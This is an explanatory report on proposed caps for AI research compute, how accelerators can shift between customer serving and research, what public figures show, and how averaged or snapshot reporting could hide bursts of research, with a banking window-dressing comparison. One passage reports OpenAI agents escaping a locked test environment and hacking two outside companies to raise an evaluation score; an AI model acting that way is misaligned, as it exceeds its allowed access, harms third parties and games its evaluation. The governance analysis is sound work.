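# Moving AI Chips Between Customer Service and Research: A Gap in Limits on Research Computing

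## What is a research compute budget, and why does it matter that chips can change jobs?

A research compute budget is a limit on the computing power ("compute") that an AI developer spends on making its models more capable. A developer can declare one, or a government can impose one. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) defines the usual form as a cap on the percentage of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research. Several groups proposed such budgets in the second half of 2026, when AI models had begun to do a substantial part of the research inside the companies that make them. The chips that answer customers' requests can also do much of that research, so such a budget is harder to check than it first appears.

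### Accelerators, training and inference

An accelerator is a chip suited to the arithmetic of AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs. The usual unit of use is the accelerator-hour, which is one accelerator in use for one hour. Many sources call this a "GPU-hour".

Developers use these chips for two broad kinds of work, training and inference. Training produces a model. The accelerators process a very large body of text or practice tasks, and a program repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Inference is running a trained model, which leaves the weights unchanged. The accelerators combine the user's text, split into tokens (words or pieces of words), with the weights to produce one new token at a time until the answer is complete. In practice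 the two kinds of work overlap. In reinforcement learning, a form of training, the model attempts a task many times, with each attempt being inference, and the training program reinforces whatever led to success.

Customer serving is inference for outside users. Internal inference is inference for the developer's own purposes, such as testing new models, generating training data or running coding agents. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, such as writing code, running it, reading the result and continuing from there. A research agent carries out AI research tasks inside an AI company.

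Suppose an engineer at a bank asks an agent to speed up a slow program, and a researcher at an AI developer asks the same agent to speed up a slow training program. Both requests reach the model as tokens and can run on the same rack of accelerators a few minutes apart, with the same weights and the same kind of multiplication. The jobs differ in who asked and in where the answer goes, since the researcher's answer helps to build the next model. An auditor who wants to tell the two uses apart therefore needs evidence from outside the computation, such as account records or the text of the requests. OpenAI has both kinds of use, because its researchers work with Codex, the coding agent that it also sells.

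AI accelerators are fungible, meaning the same chips can serve customers or do research, but only within limits. OpenAI's *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* notes that frontier training, high-volume inference and always-on agents have different requirements for chips, software, networks, power and response time. A site that works well for chatbots may work badly for a large training run. Switching from customer service to research agents should be much easier, because running the agents is also inference, although the experiments they launch may have different requirements.

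### How inference became a research input

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, gives the most detailed account so far of research agents in use inside an AI developer. At the start of the year the median researcher there, ranked by agent use, used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices OpenAI charges outside software developers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000. According to Willison's (2026) description of the company's chart, the median was about $50 a day in April and about $150 in June, levelled off into July and then climbed steeply. His best guess is that the climb began when employees gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

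Until June, the agents' total running time across the research organization was below total human working time. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, using eight-hour workdays. This ratio measures running time, and eight hours of an agent's time may be worth more or less than eight hours of a person's. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) instead described it as more than three days of research *output* per human day. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such metrics. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention, and high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote.

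Even on a cautious reading, inference now supplies a good deal of research labour. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, sets out why that matters for a limit. Researchers without compute cannot find out which of their ideas work, and compute without researchers has nothing worth running. He uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

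software progress is proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

Research agents count as labour and also occupy accelerators, so a budget that covered only training runs and experiments would leave out a growing part of the labour. The evaluation group METR attributed 80 percent of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's AI research to AI itself. Tadepalli argues that AI's share falls below half after accounting for growth in research compute, and he sees this as a reason to favour rules that restrict research compute.

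OpenAI also describes a case in which restricting one use of compute shifted it to another. On August 7, after early evidence that Astra might have critical cyberattack capabilities, the company confined work on that model to higher-security research environments. Over the following week, the GPU allocation for Astra-class reinforcement learning fell by 59.2 percent. The allocation for other classes of model rose by 17.2 percent, which made up for about 85 percent of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class work had held roughly a quarter of the total, and that the total shrank by only about 2 percent. OpenAI concludes that under new controls "compute remains valuable and flexible" and finds other uses within the research enterprise. All of this happened inside research, so it doesn't show that chips serving customers would move as readily. But the compute shifted even though nobody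 was trying to get around a rule.

### Who proposes budgets, and why

Calls for a way to slow AI development grew louder in July 2026. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said that developers might have to pace AI development to give society time to strengthen its defenses, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). As the headline suggests, a company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors.

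A week later, on July 28, employees of the leading developers published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that senior executives were among the signatories. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reports that 1,224 people signed and that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. They wanted to make a slowdown possible if it became necessary, but did not ask for one immediately. Many policies would fit this request, including a compute budget.

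The AI Futures Project, a research group best known for its forecasting scenarios, came up with numbers within about a week. One of several options in its *How to pace the US frontier* is to set minimum shares of a company's compute, for example 70 percent for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research whose code and results the company would publish. That leaves 5 percent for capabilities research. Because of the publication requirement, a regulator would not have to separate safety research from capabilities research, since a company that published capabilities work would pay for it alone and share the benefit with its rivals.

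In November the group turned to measurement. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes a system called VCAD, in which companies regularly report how they use their compute and third-party auditors verify the reports. His main argument is that almost any rule for pacing AI, even one that doesn't mention compute, fails if a company can do the forbidden work on accelerators that nobody monitors. For instance, enforcing a rule that keeps new models out of internal research for some months still requires someone to establish what all the internal accelerators are running. Lifland also wants to slow research as well as large training runs. If only the training runs pause, algorithms keep improving in the meantime, and progress may come in a burst once the runs resume.

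A week later, Larsen and Dean (2026) proposed the budget in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, which combines VCAD with a shift of compute from capabilities research to customers and safety work. Their rough estimate is that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay the "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster, by about a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up a more durable regime. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and say they are not very confident in any given detail.

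The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, proposed in August 2026 that the reallocation be conditional. Policymakers would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a developer crossed a threshold, incentives would steer compute and staff away from that activity and towards serving customers, building applications or making further automation safer. IFP names no percentage. It stresses that AI could still improve much faster under this scheme than it does today, and that how much automated research will speed up progress is poorly understood. Because the limit is conditional, an auditor would have to establish when it began to apply as well as how much compute it covered.

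International proposals mostly limit something other than the share of a company's compute that goes to research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out an example treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training, measured in arithmetic operations, and prohibit dangerous research. Rodriguez and Cox summarize Plan A, the AI Futures Project's international scenario, as having nations trade compute allowances to hold growth to one doubling a year. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), David (in Somerville) writes that the technical tools for verifying a treaty are not ready to deploy, and expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centers.

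No research compute budget binds any developer today, and everything above is a proposal. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move compute from research to inference, but that suggestion is not a commitment. As late as November 18, Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows what pacing would mean in practice. He says limits on inputs are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but he also thinks they are "fairly easy to game".

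Compute caps might also fail to slow research enough, even if everyone complied. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, cataloged 36 innovations behind two large models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used to develop each. He was sceptical of what caps could achieve alone. His evidence concerns one stage of training and predates the research agents of 2026. Agents could strengthen the case for a cap because they make research labour depend on compute, but they might also find ways to test ideas with less compute.

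### What the disclosure would contain

Under VCAD, a developer would log all its workloads, classify each by whether it contributes to capabilities research, and publish the resulting split for an auditor to verify. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), published on the proposal's website, defines the categories and gives two example splits, one without pacing and one with it. The percentages illustrate the format and are not measurements of any company.

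| Category | What it contains | Without a cap | With a cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | Inference for outside users, through websites, desktop programs or the interface for software developers | 19% | 51% |
| Capabilities research | Experiments, training, data generation, the internal inference that supports them, and customer traffic that feeds back into training | 66% | 20% |
| Safeguard classifiers | Models that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
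| Non-capabilities research | Research with minimal effect on capabilities, such as some safety work | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | Spare, broken or newly installed accelerators | 7% | 7% |

The 66 percent consists of 64 percent for research proper and 2 percent for customer traffic that the developer also trains on, directly or after paraphrase. Dean and Larsen therefore already allow for one way a single accelerator-hour can be used for both a customer and research. They describe this traffic as a subset of customer serving, but the column adds up to 100 only if the 2 percent is counted separately from the 19 percent. The second example, at 20 percent, is looser than the 15 percent cap for which they estimate the one-year delay.

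They define capabilities research broadly, as any work with a positive effect on capabilities, including work that also improves safety. They concede that a crisp definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases. They also define internal inference, but don't list it separately in the example splits because they divide it according to what it supports. Research agents that work on capabilities are therefore counted somewhere in the 66 percent, and the published split alone doesn't show how much of that figure those agents account for.

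If total compute stays fixed, moving from the first split to the second leaves capabilities research with 30 percent of its earlier compute. Under the formula Tadepalli uses, software progress would fall to about 58 percent of its earlier pace if research labour stayed the same, and to about 30 percent if labour shrank in proportion to compute. The larger the share of labour that comes from agents, the closer the result should be to 30 percent. These figures are a rough guide at best, since nobody has tested the formula on a cut of that size.

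Most of the accelerators moved out of research go to serving customers. This is deliberate, because the company keeps earning money from them and the public gets more use out of existing models. But it also leaves a large stock of working accelerators with the company that has just agreed to do less research with them. In the first split, moving a tenth of customer serving into capabilities research would add 1.9 percentage points to research's 66 percent share, an increase of about 3 percent. In the second, it would add 5.1 points to a 20 percent share, increasing research by a quarter. Under the August proposal, with 70 percent for customers and 5 percent for capabilities research, it would more than double that research. A tighter cap can therefore be defeated with a smaller fraction of customer compute, so customer serving has to be measured more accurately.

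Economists already treat the compute that serves customers as a reserve of this kind. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides one stock of compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers, so extra safety research has to draw on one of the other two. Customers are the better source if reaching the end of the period of rapid progress sooner would improve their services enough. Otherwise, it is better to draw on capabilities research as well. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) makes a similar point about countries, where more compute can mean more AI researchers or more AI workers in the rest of the economy. The transfers in Gan's model are open and go to safety research, but the same accelerators could instead be moved from customers to capabilities research.

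An auditor could miss such a transfer in three ways. First, if the rule tests an average over a reporting period, only dated records of accelerator-hours will show a burst of research within that period. Second, if the rule accepts the developer's record that an account belongs to a customer, research could be recorded as customer use, so the auditor needs to know who controls the account and where its output goes. Third, a budget for one company does not count research that an affiliate or an outside firm does on its behalf. The evidence for that research is in ownership records, contracts and the other company's own logs.

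## How much computing power is on each side, and how quickly can it move?

No large AI developer publishes how many accelerator-hours it uses for research and for serving customers. The public figures count chips or dollars instead. They suggest that OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two in 2025, and that less than a third of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. Some of the compute that serves customers could switch to research in under a second, while some would take months, depending mostly on the kind of research.

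### What the published figures count

The research institute Epoch AI released the widest set of estimates in September, in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The estimates cover all the computing power that five developers use for research, training and inference. They are measured in H100-equivalents, named after a common Nvidia GPU. A chip rated for twice as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 counts as two. The totals below come from the fuller *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

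| Developer | Median estimate, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Evidence on the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | About half of 2025 compute spending went to research and development |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Indirect evidence only |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Most of 2025 compute spending went to research and training |
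| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | No estimate |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | No estimate |

Each total covers the working chips that the developer could use at the end of December 2025. Epoch AI doesn't model how busy the chips were, so an idle chip counts as much as one that ran constantly. The totals are also nearly a year old, and computing power can grow quickly in that time. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its computing power in 2024 and again in 2025. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as the year before.

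OpenAI reportedly spent roughly $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, about $8 billion of it on research and development. From this split, Epoch AI estimates that research had about 900,000 H100-equivalents. The estimate holds only if chips for research and customer service cost about the same, and if the year's average split still applied in December. Research had a larger share in 2024, so the split had been shifting towards customer service.

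The split also depends on whether to count the chips that cloud companies use to serve a lab's models. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers, and before 2026 OpenAI booked 20 percent of that revenue and didn't pay for the compute. Anthropic has similar arrangements with Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but it pays for the compute and books all the revenue. A request made through a cloud company therefore adds to Anthropic's compute spending but not to OpenAI's. Epoch AI's high estimate is that the compute Microsoft uses this way equals a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Counting it would raise the customer share from 50 to 60 percent of the total.

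For a research budget, there is good reason to leave these chips out of OpenAI's total. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) points out that OpenAI has no operational control over them and so can't reassign them to its researchers. Including them would overstate both OpenAI's customer share and the reserve it could draw on.

Google and Meta raise the opposite problem, because they own many accelerators outside their AI labs. About half of Google's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business in 2025, including chips rented to other companies and business use of Google's Gemini models. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind and serving its models took about 46 percent of Google's compute, with a plausible range of 32 to 67 percent. About half of Meta's AI compute probably went to the systems that choose posts and advertisements. These accelerators fit neither the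 research nor the customer-serving category of a typical budget, but they could still be used for research, and a report that covers only the lab would omit them.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Company accounts are the other source. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which US regulators require before a company sells shares to the public, and it amended the filing several times in November. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that the company spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026. Most of this went to research and development, and less than a third, or under $3 billion, is estimated to have gone to serving customers.

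Anthropic's compute bill then rose steeply. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives $5.6 billion for the second quarter, and the investment research site Sacra gives $9.863 billion for the third. By comparison, the company spent $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

A 76 percent jump in cost in one quarter doesn't mean 76 percent more computing. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that about $5.0 billion of the third-quarter cost was for compute under short-term commitments. Anthropic says this costs "significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. If short-term compute cost twice as much per hour, it would have made up half of the bill but only about a third of the accelerator-hours.

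Prices can differ by more than that. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs from October 2026. Epoch AI presumes that these are Nvidia Blackwell chips, equivalent to about 280,000 H100s, which would make the price roughly $4.50 per H100-equivalent hour. The typical price under a three-year contract in August 2025 was between $1.30 and $1.60. Part of the gap is due to a general rise in prices this year, but the same spending still buys very different amounts of compute under different contracts.

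The split in spending can therefore be far from the split in accelerator-hours. Suppose a developer spends $60 on research with chips that cost $1.50 an hour, and $40 on serving customers with chips that cost $3 an hour. Research then has 60 percent of the spending but 75 percent of the accelerator-hours. A company could honestly report research's share of spending and still be well over a cap on its share of accelerator-hours.

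Shared costs add to the uncertainty. A developer that keeps spare accelerators ready for a surge in demand has to account for their cost, including the hours when researchers borrow them. It could charge every hour to customer service, because peak customer demand is the reason for having the chips, or it could charge the borrowed hours to research. Both choices can be reasonable accounting, but an auditor could see how much research took place only from the second. Investors mainly want to know whether serving customers makes money, so the developer doesn't need to settle the question in a prospectus as it would in a research budget.

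More figures of this kind will probably come out as AI companies go public. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Epoch AI was able to take figures for their spending on research compute directly from their prospectuses. But a company publishes a prospectus only once, when it lists, and its later accounts may be less detailed.

### How much a small transfer adds

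The effect of a transfer on research depends on the ratio between the two sides:

increase in research = share of serving moved × (serving ÷ research).

In Larsen and Dean's capped example, serving had 51 percent of compute and research had 20 percent, so a tenth of serving's compute equaled about a quarter of research's. If OpenAI had split its compute the same way at the end of 2025, a tenth of its serving compute would have been about 89,000 H100-equivalents. For comparison, Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, in one of the biggest known training runs of 2024.

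At a company that splits its computing evenly, as OpenAI did in 2025, moving the same tenth of customer-service computing to research would raise research computing by only 10 percent. At Anthropic, based on its spending in the first half of 2026, the increase would be less than 7 percent. Companies with no cap on research computing have little to gain from such a small transfer, so their present behaviour is a poor guide to what they would do under a cap.

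A developer can also shift its compute toward research without reassigning any accelerators already in use, by giving research the new ones. A developer that quadruples its compute in a year adds about 41 percent each quarter. If it began with an even split and gave all the new accelerators to research, research would have about 65 percent of the total after three months, and customer service would have as much compute as before. Records of when the new accelerators entered service and which jobs they ran first would show this shift.

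### How long a switch takes

Accelerators do no useful work while they are being switched between customer service and research. If a switch takes 10 minutes and the accelerators then do research for eight hours, about 2 percent of the time is lost. If they do research for only 20 minutes, a third is lost. The switching time therefore determines how short a burst of research can be and still be worthwhile, and so how short a burst an auditor must be able to detect.

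The fastest way to shift computing power to research is to send a research request to a model that is already running, where it can join the same queue as customers' requests. This takes a fraction of a second, plus any time in the queue.

Customer service and research can use the same accelerator at the same time. Serving software usually processes many requests together, because reading the weights from memory once for fifty requests is much faster than reading them fifty times. One batch can contain customers' questions and a research agent's next step, so a report needs a rule for dividing the accelerator-hour between the two uses. If a rack processes 70 million tokens for customers and 30 million for researchers in an hour, a plain token count would assign research 30 percent of the hour. This would overstate the computing used by an agent that reads a large body of code and writes a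 short correction, because a model can read many input tokens in parallel but has to write its output one token at a time.

Loading a different model takes longer. The server first stops taking new requests and finishes the open ones. It then copies the new weights into accelerator memory, sets up communication among the accelerators that share the model, and runs a few test requests. The copying time is the size of the weights divided by the speed of the connection. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. Copying it takes 10 seconds at a combined 100 gigabytes per second, but over three minutes at 5 gigabytes per second, which is more like the speed of a slow shared store. Operators can shorten the wait by keeping several models in the servers' ordinary memory, which is larger and cheaper than accelerator memory.

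Reinforcement learning requires such copying repeatedly. The accelerators that serve customers could in principle also generate attempts, but the model in training is usually not the one customers use, and its weights change as it learns. If the attempts need fresh weights every 10 minutes, a 10-second copy wastes less than 2 percent of the time, and a 200-second copy wastes a third. Generating training data with a released model avoids the repeated copying because its weights stay the same.

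Stopping a training job without losing work also requires saving its state. A common training method keeps about 16 bytes in memory for every parameter: the weights, the latest corrections to them, more precise copies of the weights, and two running averages that steady the learning. A trillion parameters therefore take up 16,000 gigabytes. If the storage system can write 200 gigabytes per second, saving everything before a planned stop takes about 80 seconds, and reading it back adds time to the restart. An unplanned stop loses the work done since the last save. If the job saves every half hour, the average loss is 15 minutes, or 2,500 accelerator-hours for a job on 10,000 accelerators. Small experiments lose much less, and a program that generates independent pieces of training data may lose only the piece in progress.

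Changing the hardware is much slower. If a group of accelerators lacks the network for a large training run, someone has to install switches and cables and test the result. Published times for rewiring a working cluster are hard to find, but the time it takes to install a new one gives some idea. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it took about three months from the delivery of its hardware to the first revenue from it. By late 2025 it had cut this to "within weeks", according to Epoch AI. New designs can take longer. Heat problems in the racks reportedly delayed many installations of Nvidia's GB200 systems by months in early 2025.

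Contract lengths vary the most. Forlini reports that Anthropic's main compute agreements run for between one and 20 years, and that its plan to lease data centers built for it involves $125.2 billion in rent over five years. A developer with such commitments can't easily give chips back, but it can change what they are used for without ending the contract. The contract matters when chips pass from one company to another. For example, if either side can leave on 90 days' notice, a data center's owner could have its chips back for its own research in about three months.

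| Change | Rough time | Main cause of delay | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send research requests to a running model | Under a second, plus any queue | Free capacity on the server | Request logs by account |
| Load another model | Seconds to several minutes | Copying weights, restarting software | Log of the model on each accelerator |
| Stop one job and start another | Minutes, or more for a large job | Saving and restoring the state of the job | Scheduler log |
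| Rebuild or install a cluster | Weeks to months | Cabling, cooling, testing | Installation records and network plans |
| Transfer rented accelerators to another company | Weeks to years | Notice periods and handover | Contracts and invoices |

The times in the first three rows are engineering estimates based on the speeds assumed above, and nobody has published timings for a whole frontier fleet. The estimates are accurate enough to distinguish seconds from months, but not to set exactly how often a developer should have to report.

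### What companies have done in practice

OpenAI has moved compute from research to customers under pressure. In March 2025, a new image generator brought ChatGPT a million users in an hour. According to *The Era of Subsidized AI Model Usage is Over*, from the investor newsletter UncoverAlpha, Altman said that the company was "forced to do a lot of unnatural things", which included borrowing capacity from its research division and delaying new features. An auditor would worry about a transfer in the opposite direction, but this one shows that OpenAI's managers decided how to divide at least some of its accelerators between research and customers, and could change that division during a surge in demand.

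OpenAI's restriction on Astra in August 2026 gives an idea of how quickly a company can move accelerators between research jobs. OpenAI's figures imply that it moved about an eighth of the accelerators in question within a week. A week is an upper limit, since OpenAI did not report how long each accelerator took to move.

Anthropic's prospectus describes a "proprietary orchestration layer", software that assigns each workload to chips and a cloud provider. Forlini reports that it covers Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, and took "years of significant investment to build". Anthropic presents it as a way to control costs and depend less on any one supplier. Those are sufficient reasons to build it, so its existence doesn't prove that Anthropic moves chips between research and customers every hour.

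Still, such software removes an important obstacle. A program written for Nvidia GPUs will not normally run on a TPU without substantial changes, so a developer with four kinds of chip might otherwise have four separate fleets. Once the same model runs on all of them, the developer can use idle chips of any kind. The software must also record where it has placed each job, and these logs could be among an auditor's best evidence.

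In less than half a year, SpaceX shifted a large stock of accelerators from its own AI work to outside customers. It owns Colossus 1 and 2, two large data center sites near Memphis, Tennessee, and Epoch AI assumes that its AI division used all of their capacity until May 2026. That month, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month to rent all of Colossus 1, which has more than 220,000 GPUs, and part of Colossus 2. Google's rental from SpaceX began in October. Together, Colossus 1 and the Google deal account for about 560,000 H100-equivalents, or 40 percent of SpaceX's mid-2026 fleet, although that fleet was still growing.

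SpaceX's accounts classify these accelerators as serving customers, but Anthropic may use them for its own customers or for research. An auditor therefore couldn't tell from one company's report what the chips are used for, and would also have to check the records of the company using them.

### What slows a switch

Network links are the main technical obstacle to large training runs. Many groups of accelerators each hold a copy of the model and process different data, and after every step they have to combine their corrections to the weights. For a model with a trillion parameters and two bytes per correction, each group has to send at least 2,000 gigabytes. This takes 0.2 seconds for a group of 200 accelerators that each have a link of 50 gigabytes per second. It takes 20 seconds if the group is at another site and shares a connection of 100 gigabytes per second. If the calculation itself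 takes 10 seconds, the accelerators would then spend most of their time waiting.

Engineers can compress this traffic or let the copies diverge between updates, and better methods for training across sites would reduce the obstacle. The obstacle barely exists for customer serving, because a thousand-token answer is only a few kilobytes of text and the copies of a model that serve different customers don't need to communicate. A developer can therefore serve customers from many scattered sites, even if none of them could host a frontier training run. Limits on these links could also help an outside party check what a site is doing.

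Moving accelerators from training to customer service is easier than moving them the other way. A cluster built for training can serve customers immediately, although its expensive network goes underused. A site built only for serving may need months of work before it can train a large model. Under a research cap, the accelerators that a developer reassigns to customers would mostly come from research clusters with their networks still in place, so they would be the easiest to take back. An auditor would benefit from knowing which accelerators had moved as well as how many.

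Mixed hardware can also slow a large training run. Colossus 1 contains about 200,000 GPUs of Nvidia's older Hopper generation and 30,000 of the newer Blackwell generation. If all the groups of chips in a run must wait for one another at every step, the slowest chips hold back the rest. Tom's Hardware reported that this mixture made Colossus 1 unsuitable for training Grok, SpaceX's own model, and that Anthropic uses the site for inference instead. "Unsuitable" is probably too strong, because an operator can run a training job on the Hopper chips alone. Still, a mixed cluster is worth more to a company that wants to serve customers than to one that wants to do a single very large training run.

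Some companies also design chips for inference. These chips may leave out connections or number formats that training needs, which saves money and power. If they took over most customer serving, the reserve for large training runs would shrink, but the reserve for research agents would not, because a chip that runs a coding agent well for a bank runs one equally well for a researcher.

Memory limits what research can run on the chips that serve customers. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter fits on 13 of them, with little room to spare. Training uses 16 bytes per parameter, which would require 200 H100s before counting intermediate results. A server with few customer requests for an hour therefore still can't start training the model it serves. Research agents also need memory beyond the weights, because the server stores intermediate results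 for every token in a conversation, and an agent that has worked for hours may have a very long history. Adding many such agents to a customer server would leave room for fewer customers.

Obligations to customers also slow a switch to research. Developers promise many business customers a certain availability or response time, and they have to keep enough capacity for the busiest hour, even though demand is lower at other times. Moving chips away at peak hours leads to slow answers, refused requests or outages. UncoverAlpha notes that Anthropic had five major outages in March 2026, when demand had outgrown its compute. A company in that position has few accelerators to spare for an unreported research project.

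Moving busy accelerators from paying customers to research would also give up a lot of revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $16.3 billion, according to Rijo, or more than $5 for every dollar it spent on serving customers. This is an average, and the least valuable tenth of requests surely earns less. Free users may bring in no direct revenue. Even so, the loss is large enough to discourage a developer from making the switch unless it values the research even more. Using idle accelerators for research, however, costs the company little beyond electricity.

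### Research agents and large training runs

A large training run depends on almost every slow step above. It needs many similar accelerators, at one site with a fast network, for weeks or months. xAI trained Grok 2 on 20,000 H100s, and Meta used 32,000 for the largest Llama 4 model. For such a run, a developer could use chips that had been serving customers, but only if they were already together in a suitable cluster. The change would last long enough to leave traces in many kinds of records, from scheduler logs to records of the missing customer capacity.

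Research agents need almost none of this. If they use the same model as customers, the developer only has to send their requests to it. If they use a stronger internal model, the developer has to load that model first, which takes minutes at most. The agents can stop when customers return and continue later from the saved text of their work. They can also run on scattered sites and on inference chips, so an auditor who looked only for large connected clusters would miss them.

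The experiments that agents start fall between the two. Many train small models or test one change to a larger one, and these need only a modest number of accelerators. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research rather than to the final training runs of its models, and found a similar pattern at other developers. These estimates predate the heavy use of agents, but they suggest that final training runs, the hardest work to move, were already the smaller part of research compute.

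That part may shrink further as agents do more. Rijo reports that Anthropic, in its November amendment, told investors it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. If inference does more of the research work, more of that work can run wherever customers' requests run, and a slow network or a long contract will do less to keep a developer within its budget.

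## What can a report miss by averaging or sampling over time?

A report on research computing can count the accelerators assigned to research, the accelerators doing research on a chosen day, or the accelerator-hours that research used over the whole period. For the same fleet, these three figures can all be accurate and still differ. They differ most when a developer uses time-slicing, running different kinds of work on the same accelerators at different times.

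### Assigned accelerators, snapshots and accelerator-hours

Suppose a developer has 1,000 accelerators, has assigned 150 to research and 850 to customers, and must keep research to 15 percent of its computing over two weeks. In the first case below, the 150 do research around the clock, and 400 of the other 850 also do research for eight hours every night. In the second, all 1,000 do research on days 3 and 4 and serve customers on the other 12 days.

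| What the report counts | Research every night | Research on two days only |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators assigned to research | 15% | 15% |
| Accelerators doing research at noon on day 10 | 15% | 0% |
| Accelerator-hours of research over two weeks | 28% | 14% |

The first developer is far over the cap, and only the accelerator-hours show it. The second is within the cap, although a snapshot on day 3 would have shown 100 percent.

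Assignments can also overstate how much research is being done, because accelerators assigned to a job may stand idle. *TIDE* (2026) measures this for reinforcement learning, where some of the model's attempts at a task take much longer than others and the accelerators that finish early wait. In a case study on eight GPUs, 20.8 percent of the GPU time in a training step was idle. The TIDE system moves the unfinished attempts onto fewer GPUs and starts training on the freed GPUs, which cut the idle share to 3.2 percent. It also reduced the GPU time used to generate the attempts from 1.14 GPU-hours to 0.80. The amount of research done in an accelerator-hour therefore varies, and a developer under a cap has a strong reason to increase it.

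A reported total can mislead if it leaves out relevant activities. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which reported direct costs of less than $6 million for its model V3. That figure left out the cost of R1, a stronger model whose output helped to train V3. The paper recommends that developers count everything they spend on a project, including discarded experiments, and justify each estimate and exemption in an itemized report.

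### What banks did on reporting dates

The best-measured example of a limit applied at a single moment comes from banking. Regulators require banks to keep their leverage ratio, which is capital divided by total exposures, above a minimum. Some banks report the ratio as of the last day of the quarter, so they can raise it by reducing their exposures for a few days. Regulators call this window dressing. The easiest business to shrink is repo, in which banks borrow and lend cash against securities for short periods, often overnight.

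Munyan (2015), in *Regulatory Arbitrage in Repo Markets*, studied daily US data from 2008 to 2014. Banks from outside the US took about $170 billion (about 10 percent of the market) out of one large repo market before each quarter-end and returned afterwards. US banks, which also had to report quarterly averages, did not withdraw in this way. In the euro area, Bassi, Behn and colleagues, in *Window dressing of regulatory metrics*, found that 36 large banks cut their repo volumes by about 12.5 percent (€66 billion) before quarter-ends and by up to 25 percent (€132 billion) before year-ends.

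These banks appear to have timed their cuts to the reporting date. Two-week loans began to shrink 10 or 11 trading days before it, one-week loans five or six days before, and overnight loans only in the last two days. Each type of loan began to shrink at about the point when a new one would still have been on the books on the reporting date. The banks closest to the regulatory minimum reduced these loans the most. An AI developer close to its research cap would have a similar incentive, and could move some of its work within seconds.

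Net figures can also hide a lot of activity. *Regulatory Incentives and Quarter-End Dynamics in the Repo Market* (2017), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, Liberty Street Economics, reports that European banks lent a net $33 billion a day in the market between dealers, but less than $0.25 billion on quarter-end dates. Their gross activity, borrowing and lending added together, fell by less than $20 billion. Japanese banks also reported snapshots, yet their borrowing in the larger market that Munyan studied hardly changed, so the incentive to cut borrowing on reporting dates doesn't always lead banks to do so.

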